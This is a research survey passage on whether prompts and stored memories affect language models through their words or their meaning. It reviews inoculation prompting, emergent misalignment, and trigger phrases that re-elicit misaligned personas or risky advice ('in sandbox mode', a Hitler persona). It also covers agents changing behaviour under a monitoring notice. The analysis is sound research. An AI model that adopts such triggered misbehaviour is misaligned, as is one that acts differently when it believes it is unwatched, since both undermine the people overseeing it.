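Some systems use the wording of a task before there is any memory to search. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SimpleARM, a robot memory that starts empty for every task. A model uses the instruction to determine what the robot should track, such as which container covers an object or how many repetitions it has completed, and how the robot may later look up these records. Other software then fills in the values from the robot's cameras and actions.

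Across 16 tasks, the robot succeeded 67.2% of the time with SimpleARM and 32.7% without memory. When the researchers removed one kind of record, such as the robot's count of its progress, success fell sharply on the tasks that relied on it and changed little on the others. Rewording only the instruction could have the same effect. If a new phrasing leads the model to leave the repetition count off its list, the robot never records the count, and neither better search nor better reading can recover it.

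The instruction also goes to the component that proposes the robot's next step, so rewording it can lower the success rate without affecting the memory. To separate the two effects, a tester could give the reworded instruction to the memory planner and the original to the component that proposes steps, then swap them. If the success rate drops only when the memory planner gets the reworded instruction, inserting the correct records by hand should restore the robot's performance.

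## Testing whether words or meaning do the work

Suppose a tester fully rewrites the lesson about tests, inserts it by hand, and finds that it keeps most of its benefit. The agent may still have reacted to a few surviving words or to the topic. To rule this out, the tester also needs to try a version that keeps the words but changes their meaning.

### The two-by-two test

Crossing the two edits gives four versions of the cue.

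| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept | "Before you submit a fix, write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." | "Submit a fix before you write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." |
| Words changed | "No patch goes out until you have built a small check that triggers the failure and seen it run cleanly." | "Store every date in UTC and write the time zone next to it." |

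The two sentences in the top row contain the same 18 words, but an agent following one of them would submit first and test later. The note about dates is a mismatched memory, used to measure the effect of an unrelated lesson.

Suppose the agent solves 52 of 100 tasks with the original, 50 with the full rewrite, 45 with the reversed lesson and 46 with the note about dates. The effect of meaning is the average gain from keeping the meaning, once with the original words and once without them. The effect of words is calculated the same way:

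Effect of meaning = ½[(52 − 45) + (50 − 46)] = 5.5 tasks

Effect of words = ½[(52 − 50) + (45 − 46)] = 0.5 tasks

The two gains from keeping the meaning, 7 tasks and 4 tasks, differ by 3 tasks. This difference is the interaction, and it would suggest that the advice works somewhat better in its original words.

With one run of each version on 100 tasks, none of this would be conclusive. If rerunning a task changes its outcome one time in five, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks. The standard deviation is the same for each averaged effect and twice as large for the interaction. Running every version ten times would reduce it to about 1 task for each averaged effect and 2 for the interaction. That would be enough to make the effect of meaning clear, but not the interaction.

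| Full rewrite | Same words, changed meaning | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the benefit | Loses it | The cue is meaning-dependent. |
| Loses it | Keeps it | The cue is wording-dependent, if the rewrite was valid. |
| Keeps it | Keeps it | The benefit comes from something both versions share, such as their topic. If the unrelated lesson helps as much, any lesson will do. |
| Loses it | Loses it | The cue needs these words in this sense, or the rewrite dropped information, or both edits made the text harder to use. |

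A reversed lesson is an imperfect control because it is still about testing bug fixes. The agent might ignore the reversed order, write the test first and do well. Its sensible reading of the advice would then look like a reaction to the words. The agent might also follow the reversed advice and do worse than it would with no lesson, which would exaggerate the effect of meaning. The tester can add a version that mentions the same things but recommends nothing, such as "The changelog lists every bug you fix and every short test you submit."

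### Keywords and technical terms

Many rewordings don't fit into one cell of the table because they change only some of the words. The version with synonyms ("Before you hand in a fix, write a small test...") keeps "fix", "test" and "bug". If it works as well as the original, those three words could be responsible. To find out, the tester can replace only those words in one version and everything else in another.

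Technical terms cause the opposite problem, because replacing one can remove meaning that no synonym carries. For example, the lesson "Use git bisect to find the commit that broke the build" names a command that repeatedly halves a project's history until it finds the change responsible for a fault. An agent told to "keep halving the history" may understand the method but still waste time writing its own script instead of running the command.

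Renaming a term can help show whether its wording or its meaning matters. The tester could add a script called "cobalt" that runs git bisect, explain what it does to the agent in every condition, and change the lesson to "Use cobalt to find the commit that broke the build." If the lesson still helps, the original term mattered because of what it referred to.

### Reversing a cue with a negation

The most direct way to keep the words and change the meaning is to add "not". Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) did this with a notice about monitoring in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. In each session, four agents running on GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. In one condition, the notice said that human researchers at a university were observing, monitoring, recording and evaluating the agents' responses. In another, it used the same terms to say that nobody was.

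The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 24.9% with the monitoring notice, 24.2% with a notice that described the monitoring but left out the university, and 20.6% with the negated notice. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that the agents must have responded to the notice's meaning, because if the words alone had triggered the change, the negated notice would have had a similar effect to the others.

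The result is weak evidence in that direction. With 20 sessions per condition and the reported standard deviations, the 4.3-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0 to 8.6 points. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the reported replication, the averages for three of the four repeated conditions agree with those from the first run to a tenth of a point. Independent runs should usually differ by a point or more with this much variation between sessions, so the replication is less reassuring than it seems.

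The design also leaves out parts of the two-by-two test. No session ran without a notice, so nobody knows how much of the 20.6% rise would have happened anyway. The words about monitoring could have caused much of it even when negated. No condition reworded the monitoring notice while keeping its meaning. The one labelled as a paraphrase changed the meaning by replacing the researchers with an automated auditing system, and the rise was 22.2%. The negated notice also told the agents that they were isolated in a closed sandbox, which may have mattered more than the "not".

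### Removing the words that give the answer away

A tester can also delete the words that seem to produce an effect, instead of reversing the cue. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, did this to study illusions about time. They gave 14 language models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer. Psychologists have found, for example, that an unexpected item in a repetitive series seems to last longer than the others. The models usually chose the story that psychology research predicts, and did so more consistently than people.

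The stories contained words that could reveal the intended answer, such as "unfamiliar" or "than usual". A model might have learned to connect such words with time passing slowly, and so chosen correctly without considering the events. Bao and Srikumar therefore had Gemma 3 27B rewrite each of 250 pairs in two ways. One rewrite removed the cue words and kept the characters, events and order. The other, an ordinary paraphrase, served as the baseline.

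Removing the cue words changed little for three of the five illusions. The familiarity effect (an unfamiliar task seems to take longer than a routine one) weakened but stayed well above chance. The largest changes came in stories that compared a busy period with an empty one. Models' preference for the empty period fell toward chance when they judged how long the period felt to the character, while their preference for the busy one grew stronger when they judged how long the passage felt to read. Ordinary paraphrasing changed most results very little, so these shifts came from losing the cue words.

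Cue words are difficult to remove without removing content. Bao and Srikumar excluded 25 of the 250 rewrites without cue words because they failed automatic checks for leftover cue words and for pairs whose lengths had become too different. One of the researchers also read the rewritten pairs and judged that 95% preserved the original events and their order.

Even a rewrite that passes can lose part of the contrast. In one pair of stories, John checks a series of safety forms. In the first story, one form has fainter ink "than usual", and in the second, every interval is "consistent". Without the cue words, the first story has a form with "lighter ink", and in the second, each check follows the one before, so the detail that the checks were alike is lost from the second story. The paraphrase of this pair is also inexact, because the sixth form becomes the last one and its ink becomes "noticeably"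 pale, which arguably adds a cue.

For some items, removing the cue words also removes the content being tested. In one pair of stories, David builds a model airplane by following either "familiar" or "unfamiliar" steps, but the steps themselves are the same, so almost nothing distinguishes the stories without those two words. Bao and Srikumar therefore conclude only that an effect that survives the removal can't come from matching the cue words. If the effect shrinks, it may have depended on the meaning those words carried. Even a surviving effect rules out only the words on the removal list, since a remaining phrase such as "lighter ink" still describes something out of the ordinary.

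### The same cue in two different tasks

Whether a cue's effect depends on its wording can vary with the task. In *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), models received the first verse of a couplet by a classical Persian poet and had to either write the second verse from memory or choose it from three candidates. Some prompts also included a prose explanation of the couplet, and others included a paraphrase of that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning but change the vocabulary and sentence structure.

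The table gives the results for 438 couplets by the poet Hafez. The last column applies the retained-benefit formula to the published scores.

| Model and task | No explanation | Original explanation | Paraphrase | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, writing the verse | 44.5% | 51.6% | 44.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, choosing the verse | 92.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing the verse | 3.6% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 29% |
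| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing the verse | 66.0% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing the verse | 51.6% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 88% |

Paraphrasing the explanation removed GPT-5.2's entire benefit when it had to write the verse, but only about a seventh of the benefit when it had to choose between candidates. This makes sense because choosing requires a rough idea of what the verse is about, which both the original and the paraphrased explanation provide. Writing the verse requires the poet's exact words, so an explanation that happens to use some of them contains part of the answer.

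The benefit is measured less precisely for writing than for choosing. GPT-5.2's gain in writing was 31 couplets, so the 0% is imprecise. With the other poet, Saadi, its score rose from 2.6% to 10.8% with the original explanation and to 6.6% with the paraphrase, so the paraphrase retained about half of the benefit. The gains in choosing are mostly much larger, and for Hafez all seven models retained at least 85% of them.

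This still doesn't prove that the models chose by meaning. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh confirmed that the paraphrases shared few phrases with the original explanations, but a model that matches words would compare the explanation with the verse. A paraphrase can differ greatly from the original explanation and still repeat a rare word from the verse. Measuring the overlap between each explanation and the correct verse would show whether word matching could explain the models' choices.

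The benchmark also gave the models every word of the missing verse in shuffled order. For Hafez's Persian poems, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success at writing the verse from 3.6% to 11.9% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 44.5% to 23.1%. For Shakespeare's sonnets, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 92.6% to 98.0%. GPT-5.2's drop on Hafez may mean that the shuffled words interfered with reciting a poem the model already knew, but the experiment can't establish this.

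### Inoculation prompting

Some of the closest comparisons of words and meaning come from research on training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples, can teach a model unwanted traits. Inoculation prompting is a way to prevent this. Developers train the model on examples that include an instruction requesting the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

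In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the resulting model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training does less to make Spanish the model's default.

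Unlike a supplied memory, the instruction is present only during training. It is meant to reduce the unwanted trait, and researchers can still test whether a reworded instruction also does so.

A more serious use concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that two quite different instructions prevented most of this. One was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The other described a model that writes code for users and included the line "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort."

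They then made a placebo from the second instruction. It kept most of the words, including the opening and closing sentences, but replaced the statement about errors, which described the unwanted behaviour, with "You notice that users often ask you to write code." The placebo did not prevent the misalignment. Since two instructions that share few words did prevent it, the results together are good evidence that meaning matters.

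Other results from the same work show that an instruction's meaning isn't enough to predict how well it will work. Both instructions that contained "malicious" reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect. Few people would have predicted this difference, though "malicious" is arguably more precise because it implies an intent to harm.

In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 25% of the time, compared with 10% before. Adding "You love owls" to the training examples prevented this increase. So did an instruction to hate owls, but an instruction to love birds did not. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is not semantic and suggest that the model learns to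 give the token "owl" more prominence.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the word "owl" from its meaning. Loving birds isn't a paraphrase of loving owls, since most birds aren't owls, and an instruction to hate owls is still about owls. The results show that the attitude mattered less than the subject. The researchers could have tested whether the word itself was necessary by describing the animal without naming it, or by naming it in another language.

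### Which wordings bring the trait back

Inoculation allows a second test of wording, because a suitable prompt can bring the trait back after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried many such prompts on versions of GPT-4.1. The training data included 90 questions answered with facts from Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, all with the same unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that formatting.

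In one experiment, the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. The persona also appeared with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," and with "When roleplaying, be funny!" Results differed greatly between models trained in the same way. When asked to be funny, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers.

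Dubiński and colleagues take these results as a sign that a few shared words can be enough. The opposite instruction supports this because it keeps the key words but reverses their meaning. The request to be funny is weaker evidence because it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never received the inoculation prompt. Part of its effect therefore did not come from the words the two prompts share.

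A second inoculation prompt, used in separate training runs, gave nearly the reverse pattern. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. The full prompt brought the persona back in about 90% of answers. When the researchers deleted only "well-known" or only "20th-century", the persona did not appear, though nearly every word was the same. But a rewording that told the model to "answer in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century" brought it back at a substantial rate.

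We would expect this pattern if the cue depended on meaning. Each deletion makes Hitler a less likely answer because it admits either obscure people or people from any century, while the rewording keeps both restrictions. But only some of the valid rewordings worked, so wording still mattered. The same base model and 90 examples produced nearly opposite results with two different prompts, and Dubiński and colleagues caution against treating either result as typical.

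The source of the training answers can matter too. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, the exact prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, while near-copies that asked for "obvious answers" or "right answers" produced none. When it learned from another model's answers, the exact prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time, and the near-copies produced some too. So whether a string of words acts as a trigger depends partly on how the model was trained, and a wording test on one model is weak evidence about another that was trained differently.

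### A cue with an invented meaning

Ordinary words come with associations that experimenters can't remove. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided some of these associations by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary. They first trained the model on documents about a mode named by the token, which said that AI systems behave unsafely in this mode but well outside it. Next they fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. They then tested it without the token.

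This let them change a cue's meaning without changing its text. When the documents connected the token with unsafe behaviour, the rate of risky advice in the final test was 31.5 points lower than without any intervention, and misbehaviour on other tests was 20.3 points lower. When other documents connected the same token with something harmless, such as relating every question to baking, the reductions were 9.3 and 13.3 points, or about 30% and 66% as large. Meaning therefore accounted for most of the reduction in risky advice, but much of the reduction in other misbehaviour came from something else. The same system prompts brought no reduction without such documents.

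The token's effect also spread to ordinary words. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant," the main model gave risky advice 21% of the time. Adding "in quarantine mode" raised this to 51%, "in simulation mode" to 43% and "in sandbox mode" to 38%. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, none of the four prompts produced any. The increase may come from the meaning of the three words, which all relate to a place set apart for testing. But the phrase "in ... mode" also resembles the training prompts, and without a control such as "in baking mode" we can't tell how much of the increase the phrase alone would cause.

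O'Brien and colleagues also tested a negation by telling models trained with reinforcement learning that they were not in the special mode. In this kind of training, a model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. There were only three training runs, and their results differed. One model misbehaved on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but misbehaved less on the other set. The third misbehaved less on both sets but did not stop completely. English synonyms for the token often triggered the behaviour too.

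In terms of the two-by-two test, both edits kept part of the effect, as if the token had come to stand for a topic, whether or not it was negated. This seems to conflict with the monitoring experiment, where the negated notice had less effect than the original. The difference may be that the notice given to GPT-5.2 was ordinary English, which the model had not been trained to associate with a particular response. O'Brien and colleagues had rewarded their models for dangerous advice whenever the token appeared, and none of the system prompts used in that training negated it, so the training did little to teach them that "not" mattered. But one experiment had three runs and the difference in the other was not significant, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

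### Prompts that people cannot read

A cue can also work when it has no meaning a person could paraphrase. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) took the texts a model wrote in response to an ordinary prompt and searched for another sequence of tokens that would make those texts as likely as possible. The results were often gibberish to a human reader, yet they led the model to behave much as it did with the original prompt. Some also worked on models that were not used in the search.

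An evil twin is a prompt that changes the words of another prompt and discards its grammar but keeps much of its effect. A successful rewording therefore doesn't show that a model read the cue as a person would. The meaning of words may still matter in these prompts, though. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that some tokens in machine-generated prompts could be deleted without any effect, and others could be replaced with unrelated tokens. But the last token was often intelligible and strongly influenced the output, and several of the other tokens were keywords at least loosely related to the text the model generated.

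Some of these edits had similar effects on prompts in ordinary language, so a few words may also produce most of a readable lesson's effect, while others contribute almost nothing. A tester could delete words from the lesson about tests one at a time to see which ones the agent's score depends on. To learn whether those words matter for their meaning, the tester would then have to replace each with a synonym and, in a separate trial, keep the word but rewrite the sentence around it to give different advice.

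## How models process a cue's words and its meaning

Deleting or replacing words shows which ones affect an agent's score, but not how the model uses them to produce its answer. Researchers can study this when a model's parameters are public, by recording its intermediate calculations and switching some of them off.

### Attention heads

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head adds of that token's value, a third list that contains the information to carry over. Researchers say a head attends to the tokens whose keys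 match best. Mistral-7B, a small model, has 1,024 heads.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy earlier text. Suppose a text contains the bird name "waxwing", which a model divides into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and another "w" appears later. An induction head matches the new "w" to the old one and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Repeating this step copies any text, including nonsense. This copying doesn't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", since the two have no tokens in common.

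### Two routes for copying

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name several tokens long, then repeated the random tokens, so that the model should expect the name again. They recorded each head's output at the last repeated token and inserted it into a second run, where different random tokens had replaced the first half and there was nothing to copy. A head that copies one token at a time should affect only the next token. The researchers therefore measured the token after that:

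Concept copying score = average of [P(second token of the name, output inserted) − P(second token of the name, nothing inserted)]

Heads with high scores are concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, the researchers replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the first random token.

Token heads tend to attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where earlier research found that models gather its meaning. In Llama-2-7b, copying score correlated moderately with the expected attention pattern (0.63 for token heads and 0.44 for concept heads), and a few heads acted as both kinds.

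The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from 1,024 unrelated documents. Each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list, which the model had to complete with the right tenth word. There were 1,024 prompts per task. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Second list | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
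| The same nonsense tokens | Accuracy collapses | Little change |
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |

English words survive both treatments because either kind of head can copy them.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into a single line that did the same thing, but the other three models got the code wrong.

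Concept heads also seem to carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on language. The researchers took the outputs of about 80 of them while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". A third group, function vector heads, helped determine the task. In one test, transferring their outputs changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

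The separation is less clean in some models and for some words. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also damaged translation, perhaps because the model had much less training than the others and its two routes had not fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7b, the difference was weaker for single-token words.

Training can also weaken verbatim copying. In Bau Lab's *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a training method that discourages such copying reduced models' performance at repeating random tokens by 66%, and a stricter version reduced it by 89%.

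### A prediction for reworded memories

Feucht and colleagues did not test supplied memories, so this paragraph infers from their results. If a memory helps because of its meaning, concept heads should still be able to carry that meaning after a rewording. But if it helps because the answer repeats part of it exactly, such as a command or a file path, rewording that part should remove the benefit, because token heads would copy the new, incorrect words.

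This fits the earlier result for Persian poetry, where paraphrasing an explanation removed its benefit to GPT-5.2 when the model had to write a verse exactly, but not when it had to choose one. It also suggests a direct test. Disabling token heads should reduce the advantage of the original wording over a paraphrase, and disabling concept heads should hurt the paraphrase more than the original. The prediction is less certain for advice such as the lesson about tests, because an agent has to act on that lesson, which is very different from completing a list of ten words.

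### Matching words over long distances

In those lists, the model could use the numbering to find each word. A memory in a long context is harder to find. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, planted a seven-digit code with a keyword in a long document, along with three decoys in the same format. The question either used the keyword or described the item without using any of its content words. The table shows how often the model gave the right code.

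| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, 5,000 back | Description, far back | Keyword, far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 63% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 44% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 84% | 0% | 94% |

"Far back" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models. The largest model still found 75% of described items at 20,000 tokens, so larger model size extended the range at which descriptions worked but did not remove the limit. The 8B figures are the least reliable, because the keyword result comes from only 16 trials and the surrounding text differed between the near and far tests.

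The models could often find the code from a description if they first wrote down a name for the described thing. This step raised Mistral-7B's correct answers from 9 to 56 out of 81, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. With the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code all 59 times. Much of the difficulty was therefore in using the description to locate the passage, as in the earlier NoLiMa tests.

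Oskin also measured where Mistral-7B's heads attend in ordinary novels. The heads most useful for predicting the next word from distant text copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. They sometimes selected a better occurrence than a rule based on the longest matching run of words did. In about four-fifths of those cases, the words just before the two occurrences didn't match at all, so meaning may help the heads select among passages that contain the right word.

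Oskin considers this consistent with the two routes but did not disable any heads to check. The experiment also reworded the question instead of the stored passage, and used descriptions instead of paraphrases. Even so, a fully rewritten lesson might fail when placed at the start of a long session but work when placed just before the task. A tester can check this by running the original and the rewrite in both positions.

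### Similar hidden states from different words

The wording of two prompts is not always a reliable guide to how similar the states they put a model in will be. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied this in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant," then tested which of 18 system prompts brought the misbehaviour back. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time when the system prompt was empty and 48.1% of the time when it was the original instruction.

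For each prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer and calculated its cosine similarity to the average state from the training examples. As a comparison, they used an embedding model to measure how similar the prompt's text was to the training instruction. They repeated this with 20 prompts on models trained to answer in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation between each similarity measure and how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back.

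| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations make some sense, because a cue can share the training instruction's subject without encouraging the same behavior. "Do not write in uppercase" asks for the opposite of the training instruction, "You always capitalize your responses," while "Write like an emergency alert system" doesn't mention capitals but may well lead to them.

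Kwon and colleagues caution that the results are correlational and cover only one family of models and two behaviours. The comparison also somewhat favours hidden states, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, although they chose it using a held-out set of prompts. For capital letters, that layer was near the output, where a hidden state may simply reflect that the next words will be in capitals. It would then predict the behaviour well but explain little about it. The result for misalignment is more informative because it came from layers further from the output.

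### A formula for sensitivity to wording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can give different answers. They treat the model as a mathematical function and use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point by a straight line:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ gᵀ(h₁ − h₀)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states that the two wordings produce at some layer, and y is a possible next token, usually the correct answer. π(y | h) is the probability the model gives to y. The gradient g lists how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes, and gᵀ(h₁ − h₀) multiplies each entry of g by the matching difference and adds up the results. Such a sum can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so, to the same approximation:

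|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If g has length 0.1 and the two states are 20 apart, the answer's log probability can differ by at most 2, so one wording could make the answer up to 7.4 times as likely as the other. The wording could also make no difference, if the states differ only in ways that don't affect this answer.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the limit still rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they tested mostly drew pictures of the same kind together.

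That comparison is weaker than it appears. The researchers scaled the image vectors to a length of 1 before measuring distances but apparently didn't scale the language model's vectors, so a distance of 70 may partly reflect larger numbers in later layers. They also didn't measure the distance between prompts with different meanings, which could be much greater. The 12 prompt templates they treated as equivalent also differ in what should come next. Some end with "Answer:", so an option letter naturally follows, while others end with the last option.

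In a further test, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of its rewording and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three-quarters, where a typical twelvefold difference in probability became twofold. This confirms that hidden states carry the effect of wording. However, we would expect some reduction anyway because the model continues from the rewording's own state, so the test doesn't show that distance matters more than direction.

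Typos usually moved the hidden state further than replacing the same number of words with synonyms did. This matches the benchmark results, where typos lowered scores more than paraphrases did. But these edits changed only one to three words, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a full rewrite.

### Carrying a prompt's effect from one wording to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compare prompts that differ in meaning, which Liu and Chu do not. They gave models the same texts or images with two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a single transformation that would turn the hidden states from the first prompt into those from the second for every input. The simplest adds the same vector to every state. More flexible ones also rotate the states, stretch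 them or mix their dimensions, and the most flexible is a small neural network.

Adding a single vector explained the largest share of the change. The transformation usually also had to mix dimensions to recover how the second prompt groups the texts. Applying these transformations could change a model's answers. A model asked whether an image contained people would then often reply with a number, as if it had been asked how many there were.

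To test rewording, they fitted transformations to three paraphrases of the second prompt and checked them against hidden states from its original wording:

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

X_A contains the hidden states for new texts or images with the first prompt, and X_B contains their hidden states with the original second prompt. The transformation f is the one fitted to a paraphrase. R² is 1 if f reproduces the second prompt's states exactly and 0 if it does no better than leaving the first prompt's states unchanged.

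In Llama3-8B, transformations fitted to the paraphrases did almost as well as those fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, which also processes images, they came close only in the deeper layers. This suggests that wording affects early layers more, while later layers respond more to what the prompt asks for. Liu and Chu found that two paraphrases can grow further apart in later layers, which is consistent with this interpretation if prompts with different meanings separate even more.

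The paraphrase test covered one dataset per model and three rewordings of a short question, and it compared only hidden states. The experiments that changed the models' answers used transformations fitted to the original wording, so they don't show that a transformation learned from a paraphrase would change answers as well.

### Using internal evidence in a rewording test

Internal measurements can distinguish between explanations that predict the same score. For example, disabling token heads and then concept heads could help show whether a reworded lesson works through its meaning or through a few words kept from the original. Disabling heads may make the agent worse at everything, so the tester has to measure the score without the lesson again under each condition. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen heads would serve as a control.

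Hidden states could also help a tester choose which rewordings to run. A rewording that puts the model in an unusual state is worth testing fully, even if its text looks close to the original. But similar states don't show that a rewording is valid, because two prompts can have the same effect on a model and mean different things to a person. For example, "Write like an emergency alert system" is not a paraphrase of an instruction to use capitals, even if the two produce similar states.

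Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. The developers of Claude and GPT don't release the parameters of their leading models, so outside researchers can't disable heads in them or read their hidden states. For those models, evidence about rewording still has to come mainly from their answers.

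## What tests have found for hints, personal facts and personas

Most rewording tests for a particular kind of cue are small checks added to larger studies. They can easily miss a moderate effect, and several reword something other than the cue.

### Personal facts

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude store facts about their users and put them in the context of later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such facts do harm. Each of its 500 samples pairs a question with 4 to 16 stored facts. In 200 samples, some facts belong to another part of the user's life, and the model should leave them out. In another 200, the facts include a belief that may lead the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The last 100 test whether the model uses helpful facts.

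In one sample, the user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and the model has a stored fact about the user's fear of deep water. Models tended to bring up the fear when they should have just recommended films.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant facts and about 98% for beliefs. In a mismatched-memory control, which swapped memories at random between samples, failures from irrelevant facts fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of these failures depend on the content of the particular facts.

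The rewording check compared original and paraphrased questions on 50 samples. These are the failure rates for irrelevant facts:

| Model | Original question | Paraphrased question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36% | 34% | 1 fewer failure |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 64% | 3 fewer failures |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 76% | 4 more failures |

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the failures do not depend on surface wording. A sample of 50 is too small to establish this. Each model answered both versions of every question, so the precision depends on how many outcomes changed in either direction, and the paper gives only the totals. Suppose that ten of Gemini's outcomes changed, with seven new failures and three new successes. The formula used earlier for paired tasks then gives:

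Standard error = √(10 − 4²/50) / 50 ≈ 6.2 points

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 20. With ten changed outcomes, the result would be statistically significant only if at least nine changed in the same direction, a shift of at least 16 points. If outcomes changed at the same rate in a larger test, measuring the shift to within 5 points would take about 300 samples, but the whole benchmark has only 200 of this kind.

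Another of their checks, which compared system prompts and also used 50 samples, gives a rough idea of the noise floor. With the standard prompt and the original questions, Llama 4 Maverick failed 62% of the time in that check and 70% of the time in the paraphrase check, under what should be the same conditions. The two checks may have used different samples, but this 8-point gap is as large as any change in the table.

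Failure rates on the belief samples look even steadier, with Gemini 3 Pro at 100% for both versions and GPT-5.2 at 52%. However, a rate near 100% can hide a substantial improvement, because the benchmark counts a sample as failed if any of three responses fails. If each response fails independently with probability p, the sample fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. A paraphrase that lowered p from 90% to 70% would then lower the reported rate only from 99.9% to 97.3%.

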